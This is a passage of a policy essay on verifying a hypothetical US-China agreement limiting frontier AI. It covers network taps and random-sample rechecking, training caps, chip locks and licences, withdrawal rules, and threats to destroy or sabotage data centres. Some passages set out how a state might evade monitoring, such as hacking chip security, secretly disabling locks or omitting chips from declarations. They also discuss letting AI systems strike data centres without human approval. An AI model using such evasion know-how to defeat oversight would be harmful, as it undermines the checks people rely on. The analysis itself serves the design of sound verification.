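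A current sensor reveals few of the inspected state's secrets, because it doesn't read the model, the data or users' questions. Baker and colleagues suggest that both sides rule out hidden functions by using the same simple design and each taking apart a random sample of the devices.

### Recording the traffic and checking a sample

Cankaya proposes a system that could identify the model a chip is running, which a power sensor cannot do. The system is meant to work even if neither state trusts the other's chips.

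Guards and inspectors first make sure that a group of servers can communicate with the outside world only through known cables. A network tap on each cable copies the traffic and computes hashes of it, and only the hashes go to the inspecting state. A glass splitter on the outgoing fibre gives the operator a copy of the signal, so the operator can confirm that the tap is sending nothing else. The operator keeps the traffic, along with a record of which job each part belongs to.

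Later, the inspecting state picks hashes at random, and the operator must put the matching data into an isolated facility inside its data centre. The facility holds at least three separate sets of computers, belonging to the operator, the inspecting state and a third party. Each set checks that the data match the hashes, reruns the computation and tests it against the agreed rules, such as whether it was inference and whether the model was on an approved list. If all the sets produce the same compliance result, that result leaves the facility and the data stay inside.

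An operator that cannot produce data matching a hash has failed the check. A rerun that gives a different result is harder to interpret, because the cause might be a lie, a software bug or a faulty chip. The two states would need to agree in advance on how to investigate, and Cankaya does not specify a procedure.

This approach is attractive because the parts both states must trust, such as glass fibres, are simple enough to inspect. According to Cankaya, arms control researchers have tried for three decades to build electronics that two rival states could both trust, and have succeeded only with extremely simple chips.

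Harack and colleagues describe a similar system but would send the data to a neutral data centre that the two states built together. Cankaya prefers a facility at each site, so that secrets never leave the building. That leaves more facilities to guard, and even a very small leak from one of them could matter. A state with a valuable model would probably still choose to keep it at its own site.

The system also has to reproduce results exactly. AI chips round sums slightly differently depending on the order in which they add the numbers, so the operator must log details such as how many requests it processed together. Cankaya has demonstrated exact reproduction on a small model. Training is harder to monitor than inference because the chips exchange far more data during training. The guarded perimeter must therefore either enclose the entire training cluster or use much faster taps.

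*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) specifies the tap in detail. They expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as a small team of engineers for a few months. Their software simulation handled about 39 megabits a second, whereas a typical link at the edge of a data centre carries 100 gigabits, roughly 2,500 times as much. Existing network equipment already does similar work at such speeds, but the complete device still needs testing. They aim for the whole system to take weeks or months to deploy and to add less than 10%, ideally less than 1%, to the cost of the hardware it monitors.

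### How many records to check

Rerunning everything would require about as much computing as the original work. Fortunately, a small sample is enough to catch widespread cheating. If a fraction *f* of the records is false and inspectors check *n* of them at random, the chance of finding at least one false record is

1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ

If 0.1% of records are false and inspectors check a random sample of 3,000, the chance that the sample includes at least one false record is about 95%. Cankaya gives figures for how this chance changes with sample size.

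| Records checked | Chance of detection if 1% are false | Chance of detection if 0.1% are false |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63% | 10% |
| 300 | 95% | 26% |
| 1,000 | over 99.9% | 63% |
| 3,000 | almost 100% | 95% |
| 10,000 | almost 100% | over 99.9% |

The formula doesn't include the total number of records, so finding a given share of false records takes no more checks at a huge data centre than at a small one. But a forbidden run of a given size makes up a smaller share of a huge data centre's work. At a third of its peak speed, Horinger could reach MIRI's cap of 10²⁴ FLOP in a little over five hours, or about 0.06% of a year. If the records were spread evenly over time, checking 3,000 of a year's records would give an 83% chance of detecting that run, and checking about 5,000 would give a 95% chance. Inspectors could instead check about 420 records each month, which is the same amount of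 work over a year but would probably reveal the violation within weeks.

The formula assumes that the operator cannot predict or influence which records inspectors choose, and that checking a false record always exposes it. If inspectors caught only half of the false records they checked, the 95% chance of detection in the first example would fall to 78%.

It also assumes that the records cover all the chips. If a state left 2% of its chips off the register, inspectors could examine every record from the other 98% and still learn nothing about the missing 2%, which is 20 times the 0.1% they were looking for.

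Cankaya's backup plan uses zero-knowledge proofs, which would remove the need for an isolated facility. With such a proof, an operator can show that it performed a computation as claimed without revealing the data. Proving one pass through a fairly small language model takes about 13 minutes on one chip, but Cankaya calculates that 100 chips set aside for this work could produce about 11,000 proofs a day for a fleet of 200,000. If all of them passed, inspectors could be 95% confident that less than 0.028% of that day's requests broke the rules. However, existing proofs do not reproduce the rounding in AI chips exactly, and most require the operator to reveal the design of its model.

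### A training cap

A complete ban on training at a site is simpler to check than a cap, because any training there would be a violation. Under a cap, inspectors have to measure each run and decide whether several runs should count as one.

Baker and colleagues propose rerunning random segments of a training run to see whether they produce the claimed results. Inspectors would also compare the amount of computing a state declared with the amount expected from its power use. A small violation could fall within either method's margin of error.

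Their report therefore concentrates on violations that involve thousands of chips for several months. Even 2,000 H100s running for two months would perform about 10²⁵ FLOP, ten times MIRI's cap of 10²⁴. A system that could reliably detect secret frontier training might still miss a run just above that cap. Negotiators who want a low cap would need much more precise verification or would have to accept detecting only large breaches.

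AI chips could in principle sign certificates stating which code and data produced a model. Some chips already have features that could support this, such as allowing only approved system software to run or letting two parties compute on private data without seeing it. Harack and colleagues think existing features could allow a rapid rollout on some chips, but Baker and colleagues expect current versions to be hackable. They cite 55 flaws found in 2024 in security technologies of this kind from Intel and AMD, and estimate that replacing 4 million H100s would cost $120 billion. Their caution seems right for an agreement between rival states, because the inspected state would hold the chips in its own buildings and have plenty of time to attack them.

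Verifying a cap also puts the most secrets at risk, because the isolated facility would need the code, the training data and the model itself to confirm how a developer trained the model. If it worked, the facility would give inspectors a better chance of detecting violations without showing them more, which would ease the conflict that Coe and Vaynman describe. But a leak from the facility would expose what the leading state most wants to protect.

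### Limits on research

Inspectors have nothing to count or rerun until researchers test an idea on chips. Large experiments would appear in the same records as other training, but small ones might not. Baker and colleagues chose to monitor computing partly because algorithms leave a much smaller physical trace.

Most of the evidence would have to come from interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence agencies. Governments could start using all three quickly, but an interviewer who knows enough to recognise a forbidden idea could also bring it back to their own country. Limiting interviewers to a narrow list of questions would reduce that risk but make violations easier to miss. Better lie detectors might help, but Baker and colleagues decline to recommend developing them because governments could abuse them.

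AI could also leave inspectors with fewer people to interview, because a forbidden project would need fewer human researchers if AI systems did most of the research. Companies would still need managers and people to build and maintain data centres. Baker and colleagues suggest training AI systems that do engineering work to refuse forbidden work and report it, but a government would have to leave that training in place on the systems it meant to use for cheating.

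*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) acknowledges that studies of verification methods, including its own, could help people evade them. But a secret method gets less testing, and the other state has less reason to trust it. Baker and colleagues would publish some details and keep others confidential.

### Six layers and how long they would take

Baker and colleagues sort the main methods into six layers:

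- security features built into chips
- network taps
- sensors that measure things such as power use
- whistleblower programmes
- interviews with staff
- national intelligence

Once fully developed, each verification layer could check a whole agreement by itself, so a state would not have to rely on any one of them. If three independent layers each had a 50% chance of catching a violation, all three would miss it one time in eight. In practice the layers would also support each other, because tampering with a sensor or a chip requires people who might reveal it.

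The three layers that rely on people need relatively little preparation, but Baker and colleagues expect that a determined state could get around the technical layers until research and infrastructure have advanced substantially. They don't estimate when that will happen.

Harack and colleagues estimate that engineers might design, build and deploy verification devices outside the chips in as little as several months of focused work. Verifying rules on data centres appears possible within a few years. New features inside chips would take several years to reach a meaningful share of the world's supply, and would probably need the cooperation of companies such as Nvidia and Huawei.

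The estimate of several months covers only the devices. An agreement would also require both states to vet the designs, install the devices at every site, build secure facilities for analysis and agree on what to do about an alarm. A sensor for each chip would mean installing millions of sensors. Using one for each rack of servers would be much quicker to install but less precise.

### Prototypes in 2026

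Kimpson's experiment used a chip hosted by Amodo, a hardware engineering firm. Amodo is also building a pilot system that combines network taps with recomputation on a rack of H200s, according to its *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*.

Another company, Lucid Computing, plans a tougher test. Its *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe* describes an 18-month project on 16 H100 chips in a government-funded research institute. Equipment will check where the chips are, what they are doing and which model they have loaded, while the institute's own security team tries to defeat it. Lucid won't see the team's test plan in advance, and the results will be published even if the equipment fails.

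One of the project's targets is to estimate computing from power use with an error of no more than 10%. That would be useful for checking a chip declaration but not for enforcing a low cap. At a site with 81,000 H100-equivalents, a 10% error corresponds to about 8,100 of them. Running at a third of their peak speed, these could reach 10²⁴ FLOP in a little over two days. Lucid Computing says that its system is not good enough for a treaty and that nobody has solved the problem of scaling from two servers to 100,000 chips.

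It also reports Amodo's discouraging assessment of the field. The algorithms for recomputing work have made significant progress, but the security of recomputation servers, the installation of taps and physical security are behind schedule. No one has started trying to break a recomputation system.

The field is still small. Baker and colleagues found $4.1 million in grants in 2024 for one leading family of devices, and expected another $2 million to $10 million in 2025 for hardware mechanisms in general. In May 2026, more than 100 researchers and engineers attended *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), a meeting on how to produce trustworthy evidence about AI systems without unrestricted access to them.

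An earlier workshop of about 40 people roughly agreed on what a first product should look like. But participants found that China had essentially no research community working on verification for AI treaties, Cankaya reports in *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector*. This could delay an agreement even if the engineering went well, because Chinese officials would have good reason to distrust monitors that only Western researchers had designed and tested. Their own experts would need time to examine the equipment or build an alternative.

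### What inspectors could check in 2027

The AI Futures Project's November 2026 *Q3.5 Timelines Update* forecast that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will likely arrive in 2027 unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. If Lucid's 18 months began in December 2026, they would end in June 2028. A serious programme that started in early 2027 and took three years would finish in 2030. Of the preparation times above, only the most optimistic ones for simple devices would end within 2027.

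The forecast may be too early, and an agreement that slowed AI development would give engineers more time. But governments that want to act in 2027 should assume they will have only inspectors, satellites, informants and, at best, a few experimental sensors.

| Concession | What inspectors could check without new devices |
|---|---|
| Chip declaration | The number of chips at large declared sites, and samples of serial numbers from factory records |
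| Notice of training runs | Whether interviews and documents are consistent with the notices |
| Inference only | Whether chips are switched off, but not what running chips compute |
| Training cap | Runs that inspectors attend, with only weak evidence about others |
| Limits on research | What employees and documents reveal |

Only the chip declaration could be checked well by the end of 2027, and only for large sites and chips with good sales records. Notices of training runs would still be worth exchanging, because a false notice gives whistleblowers and spies a specific claim to contradict.

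For the other stages, inspectors could replace a difficult check with an easier one. Kokotajlo, for example, suggests feeling whether the chips are cold. The two states could switch off an agreed number of chips while engineers worked on sensors. Inspectors would seal the equipment and leave tamper-evident cameras, as the IAEA does at nuclear sites. Switching off 50,000 H100s, at about $30,000 each, would leave $1.5 billion of hardware unused, so neither government would want the shutdown to last long.

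A cap on training would be the hardest limit to move to an earlier stage. Without an isolated facility, inspectors would have to stay in the data centre and read the developer's code and training records. The leading state would then be showing its rival the information that the new devices are meant to keep secret.

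## Which steps can be reversed, and what deters withdrawal

A government that cannot fully verify its rival's compliance will want to be able to take back its own concessions. It can reverse some within hours but can never reverse others. Most of the reversal times below are rough estimates, since no state has ever had to reverse an AI agreement.

| Step | How a state undoes it | Delay | What it doesn't get back |
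|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosing sites or publishing research | It can't | – | The secret |
| Admitting inspectors | Expels them | Days | Whatever they have learned |
| Pausing training | Restarts the runs | Hours | Time lost to a rival that kept going |
| Linking chips with slow cables | Rewires the data centre | Days to weeks | Very little |
| Moving chips into storage or abroad | Brings them back, if their keeper allows it | Weeks to months | The value they lost in the meantime |
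| Destroying chips | Buys or makes new ones | Months to years | The cost of the old ones |
| Dismantling chip factories | Rebuilds the industry | A decade or more | Skills and suppliers that have moved on |

Scher and colleagues suggested the slow cables. With 2025 methods, chips exchange far more data during training than during inference, so a data centre with low-bandwidth cables can run models but can hardly train them. To resume training, the owner would have to rewire the building, and resident inspectors would notice.

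Undoing a step doesn't always undo its effects. A leading state that paused AI development while its rival continued could resume the day it decided to, but its lead would be smaller, and it could regain what it lost only by advancing faster than its rival.

Destroying equal numbers of chips would also be a greater sacrifice for China than for the United States. Huawei produces much less computing power than Nvidia, so China would need much longer to replace 50,000 H100-equivalents from its own factories.

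### Hours to the cap, months to an advantage

Breakout time depends mostly on how many chips a state can use at once. Scher and colleagues assume that an H100 performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second during training, roughly half its top speed. The time needed for a run is then

seconds = FLOP ÷ (H100-equivalents × 10¹⁵)

With 100,000 H100-equivalents, a developer would reach MIRI's cap of 10²⁴ FLOP in about 2.8 hours. With 1,000 it would take about 12 days, and with 16, the most that MIRI would leave unmonitored, about two years. The last column below is for a run a thousand times larger than the cap, a size chosen only for illustration.

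| H100-equivalents | Time to 10²⁴ FLOP | Time to 10²⁷ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 12 days | 32 years |
| 81,000 (Horinger) | 3.4 hours | 143 days |
| 100,000 | 2.8 hours | 116 days |
| 1.1 million (Colossus 2) | 15 minutes | 11 days |

A training cap is very easy to abandon if nobody controls the chips. As long as the chips stay in their racks with power and fast cables, a government that changes its mind can exceed the limit the same day.

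But exceeding the cap would not bring a decisive advantage. Training DeepSeek-R1 took about four times as much computation as the cap allows, and anyone can download it. A state that slightly exceeded the cap would probably get a weaker model than DeepSeek-R1, unless its training methods had improved greatly. To pull ahead, it would need much larger runs, many experiments to prepare for them, and time to put the results to use. Nobody knows how much computation that would require, but it would probably take even a very large site weeks or months.

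The leading state would also break out faster. If both states dropped the cap, Colossus 2 could finish the larger run in 11 days, and Horinger would need a head start of more than four months to finish first. The trailing state therefore has more to fear from the agreement collapsing, even if it causes the collapse.

Inspectors may not have enough time to respond. Under MIRI's draft, a state accused of cheating has 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain itself. If the Executive Council then immediately approves a challenge inspection, the state has another 24 hours to let inspectors in. After those six days or so, a run of 10²⁷ FLOP would be 4% complete at Horinger but more than half complete at Colossus 2, so the same timetable would protect the United States much better than China.

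### The price of an easy exit

Governments are more willing to join an agreement they can easily leave, because they won't be stuck with a partner that cheats. Osgood wanted early steps to be reversible for this reason. But a rival can leave just as easily, which makes its promise less reliable, and this matters more once the steps are large.

A good compromise would be a step that a state can reverse, but that takes longer to reverse than its rival needs to notice, decide what to do and act. A pause doesn't meet this standard if the state can restart within hours. Putting chips in sealed storage may meet it, because breaking the seals would alert the other side weeks before the chips were running again.

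Scher and colleagues considered a much stronger measure, in which governments would destroy existing chips and close the factories. A state that wanted to build superintelligence might then need a decade or more to rebuild the hardware. They decided against this because the world would lose the use of existing AI, and because they expect monitoring to work. Instead, their draft is mainly meant to speed up the response. It would gather chips into fewer sites, which rivals could watch and disable more easily, and they suggest that inspectors should be able to reach every site within 12 hours from an international airport.

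### A year's notice, and no chips to take home

MIRI's draft agreement has no end date. A state may withdraw if "extraordinary events" have put its supreme interests at risk, a condition from older arms control treaties, but it must give 12 months' notice. The Chemical Weapons Convention requires 90 days' notice, and the Outer Space Treaty requires 12 months.

During those 12 months, the departing state must also give up its large clusters and advanced chip-making equipment. It can either send them abroad, into custody that the Executive Council approves, or make them permanently unusable. Scher and colleagues found no ready precedent for this requirement. Members can keep running existing models, so a state that left by the rules would be worse off than one that stayed.

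A government that had decided to race would have no reason to give notice of withdrawal, since it could start training within hours. Scher and colleagues acknowledge this problem and cite North Korea, which left the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and kept building weapons despite UN sanctions.

The clause is harder on a state that leaves for a good reason. If Washington discovered a secret Chinese training project, it could withdraw legally only by surrendering the chips it needed to keep up, so it would be more likely to ignore the clause and break the agreement openly. Negotiators could let a state suspend its own obligations while its rival was cheating, and require it to surrender chips only if it left without such a cause. The two governments would still need a way to establish who had cheated, and in MIRI's draft either can block such a finding. A departing superpower could presumably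 also block any decision on where its chips go, because the Council acts by consensus.

### Off-switches and licences

Scher and colleagues mention stronger measures that they left out of the draft. American and Chinese officials could install off-switches in each other's clusters, so that either government could permanently shut down the other's chips. Alternatively, factories could build a lock into every new chip so that the chip would stop working unless several governments kept renewing its licence.

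An off-switch works only if its signal arrives, so an owner planning to cheat would try to block the signal. A licensed chip stops unless its licence is renewed, so blocking its signal would only make it stop sooner. But it would also stop if a cable broke or an official forgot to renew the licence, and its owner would depend on a rival's cooperation every day.

The longer each licence lasts, the more computing a defector could do before it expires. In 30 days, 100,000 H100-equivalents could perform about 2.6 × 10²⁶ operations, 260 times MIRI's cap. A one-day licence would limit a defector to about nine times the cap, but a licensing outage of a day or two could shut down hospitals and banks that relied on the chips. Licences of about a week might be a tolerable compromise, at least while AI is only one part of the economy.

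Neither device is ready. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that locks able to resist a capable government would take two to five years to develop, although weaker versions might take only months. They are optimistic that owners could refit existing chips in one to two years if governments were already tracking them. A state might also find a way to secretly disable its locks, and its rival would find out only when the rival tried to use them.

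### Data centres as hostages

*AI 2040* makes mutual vulnerability central to its plan. Under what the AI Futures Project calls "mutually assured compute destruction", the United States and China could each destroy the data centres the other had built since the deal began. Older data centres would be exempt.

The group includes this safeguard because its plan lets both countries keep adding chips. A critique from the research organisation Forethought, *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder*, calculates what would happen if the deal failed and nobody destroyed anything. In the scenario, the world has about 100 times as much compute in 2033 as in 2030, and about 10,000 times as much by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that each tenfold increase would make an intelligence explosion about five times faster. An explosion that would have lasted a year without the deal would therefore take about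 two weeks in 2033 and less than a day in 2040. A defector could also immediately use every training method that companies had published but governments had banned.

In his interview with 80,000 Hours, Kokotajlo described two ways to make the destruction possible. One is a chip that needs regular codes from the rival country. The other, cruder but harder to hack, is for the United States to build its new data centres in Mongolia, within China's reach, and for China to build its own in Canada. If the deal collapsed, each country could seize the other's sites, and the staff would probably wreck the chips before the troops reached them. Kokotajlo thinks this would be less likely to start a world war than Chinese missiles hitting data centres in Virginia. He would use both methods, partly because some politicians distrust technical locks and others would never agree to build abroad.

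### Would anyone press the button?

In nuclear deterrence, each side refrains from attacking because the other would retaliate. Forethought points out that under the AI Futures Project's plan, the same threat of retaliation would protect a country that cheats. If the United States started a forbidden project, China would hesitate to destroy the American data centres because it would then lose its own.

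Kokotajlo replies that the consequences are meant to be severe, so that governments would wreck each other's data centres only to stop something they fear even more, and not over a tariff. A milder dispute would lead to ordinary diplomatic pressure, so some risky research would go ahead.

His reply is persuasive for the first few years but weakens as AI spreads through the economy. Suppose a government thinks a disaster would be as bad as losing its whole economy, and its vulnerable data centres support 20% of that economy. It would gain by sacrificing them only if it thought the chance of disaster was above 20%. If they came to support 60%, that threshold would rise to 60%. Officials who feared human extinction would act at much lower odds, but a deal that has to last until 2040 can't rely on every future leader sharing that fear.

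Forethought argues that a rival would have to destroy a defector's chip factories and billions of robots as well as its data centres, because the defector could otherwise quickly rebuild. By then, the factories and robots might make up most of the physical economy. Forethought notes that Nvidia successfully lobbied Washington to lift export controls on its chips, and expects far stronger pressure against destroying most of an economy.

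China would have another reason to hold back. In the scenario for 2040, it has 20% of the world's compute and the United States has 35%. Each country keeps some chips in protected storage, and the United States has 80% of all stored chips while China has 8%. If both sides destroyed everything outside storage, China's compute would fall from more than half of the United States' to a tenth.

Even a government that wanted to act might be too late. If its inspectors took days to detect a violation, the defector could finish its intelligence explosion, or copy the new model elsewhere before losing its data centres. The defector could also send troops to defend the data centres. Forethought suggests banning each country's forces from the area around its own foreign data centres. The arrangement is harder with three powers, since the United States might have to rely on China to destroy a European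 site beyond American reach.

To prevent hesitation, Forethought also suggests letting highly reliable AI systems bomb data centres without human approval if they detect a violation. This would make the threat more believable, but a single software error could then destroy much of the world economy. Governments would also have to trust AI with weapons, even though they signed the agreement because they didn't yet trust AI.

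### False alarms and first strikes

Radar can show that a rival has launched missiles. In an exchange about the critique *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, its author argued that AI has no equivalent. Warnings would come from experts, who often disagree about whether a project is dangerous. Public research logs would help governments find out quickly what a company was doing, but experts would still have to judge whether it was dangerous.

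The critic also worried that a government might use the power for unrelated purposes. China could gain from both sides losing their data centres if its economy depended less on AI than America's. An unstable president might use the power for no good reason. The heavy losses that Kokotajlo relies on would deter this only if both countries had about as much to lose.

Friedman argues in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that vulnerable data centres might even encourage an attack. Nuclear powers keep some weapons where an enemy can't destroy them, so they can wait after a warning before responding. But a government whose rival could seize its data centres at any moment might feel it had to act first.

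The strength of that pressure would depend on the device. With licensed chips, a government gains little by striking first, since its rival can still refuse to renew the government's licences. With data centres abroad, it might gain a lot by sending troops to protect its own sites before seizing the other side's. Licences are therefore safer in a crisis, if they work, but foreign sites protect better against a secret technical flaw.

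### The countries in between

Friedman objects that the plan treats Canada and Mongolia as convenient locations and overlooks their own interests. Canada would agree to host Chinese property that American troops might seize, and Mongolia would face the same prospect from China.

Kokotajlo isn't committed to those two countries and expects several others to volunteer. Mongolia has almost no AI industry. In return for hosting the sites, it could ask for money, part ownership or the right to see what happens inside them. It would also gain power over the chips, because it could destroy them itself.

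That would make hosting more attractive, but it would also add a third government to the agreement. A host could threaten to close a site during a dispute over rent, or refuse to let a foreign army in. Kokotajlo expects difficult negotiations over who should have the power to destroy what, and accepts that they might fail.

### Building less to destroy

According to Friedman, the AI Futures Project estimates about a 48% chance that its own deal would collapse or be seriously impaired within ten years. At those odds, what the two countries would have left after a collapse matters almost as much as how well the deal works.

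Less would be left if the deal restricted new data centres instead of software, the reverse of Plan A. Forethought argues for restricting data centres first because that keeps options open. If the software turned out to be too dangerous, governments could later let companies build more chips and rely on those for progress. But if they started by building chips and then found they couldn't monitor or destroy them reliably, they would have to persuade the owners to scrap very expensive hardware.

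Kokotajlo is right that chips, unlike algorithms, can be destroyed, but governments probably wouldn't destroy them. So Forethought's order seems safer for a deal with a high chance of early collapse.

Friedman recommends a more modest agreement, with narrow obligations, reversible concessions, withdrawal periods and a third party to settle disputes. Neither government would have to put its economy at the other's mercy. It would do less to stop a state determined to race, but would give that state much less to exploit.

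### Sabotage without a treaty

States can also threaten each other's AI projects without any agreement. In 2025 Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argued that the leading AI powers were already in this position, which they called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). A state that made an aggressive bid for sole dominance in AI could expect its rivals to sabotage the project, perhaps by secretly spoiling a training run or, at the extreme, by attacking the data centres.

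MAIM avoids some of the problems of the AI Futures Project's plan. A state that sabotages one training run doesn't automatically lose its own data centres, so it can use the threat with less hesitation. MAIM also doesn't require Canada or Mongolia to agree to host anything. But the target may retaliate, and the two sides have no agreed limit on retaliation. Secret sabotage is also a poor warning. Training runs fail for innocent reasons too, so a government may not realise it has been warned, or may blame a rival for an ordinary fault.

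MIRI's draft would set rules for the same threat, which it allows as a last resort. A state that attacked another's AI hardware would have to name its target publicly and say what would make it stop, and the other members would promise not to retaliate. The Executive Council would review the attack afterwards. Scher and colleagues cite precedents including Stuxnet, the computer worm that destroyed Iranian centrifuges, and the air strikes on Iran in June 2025.

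The rules might keep a small attack from growing into a war between members that still trusted the agreement. They would probably matter much less between the United States and China, since a nuclear power whose data centres had been attacked would be unlikely to base its response on whether the attacker had filed the right statement.

The threat of sabotage also makes the earlier stages of a bargain harder. A state that expects an attack on its data centres has reason to hide them, bury them or spread them out, and to leave them off a chip declaration. If Washington wants Beijing to declare its sites, it may have to promise not to attack them while the declaration remains accurate, and Beijing would have to take that promise on trust.
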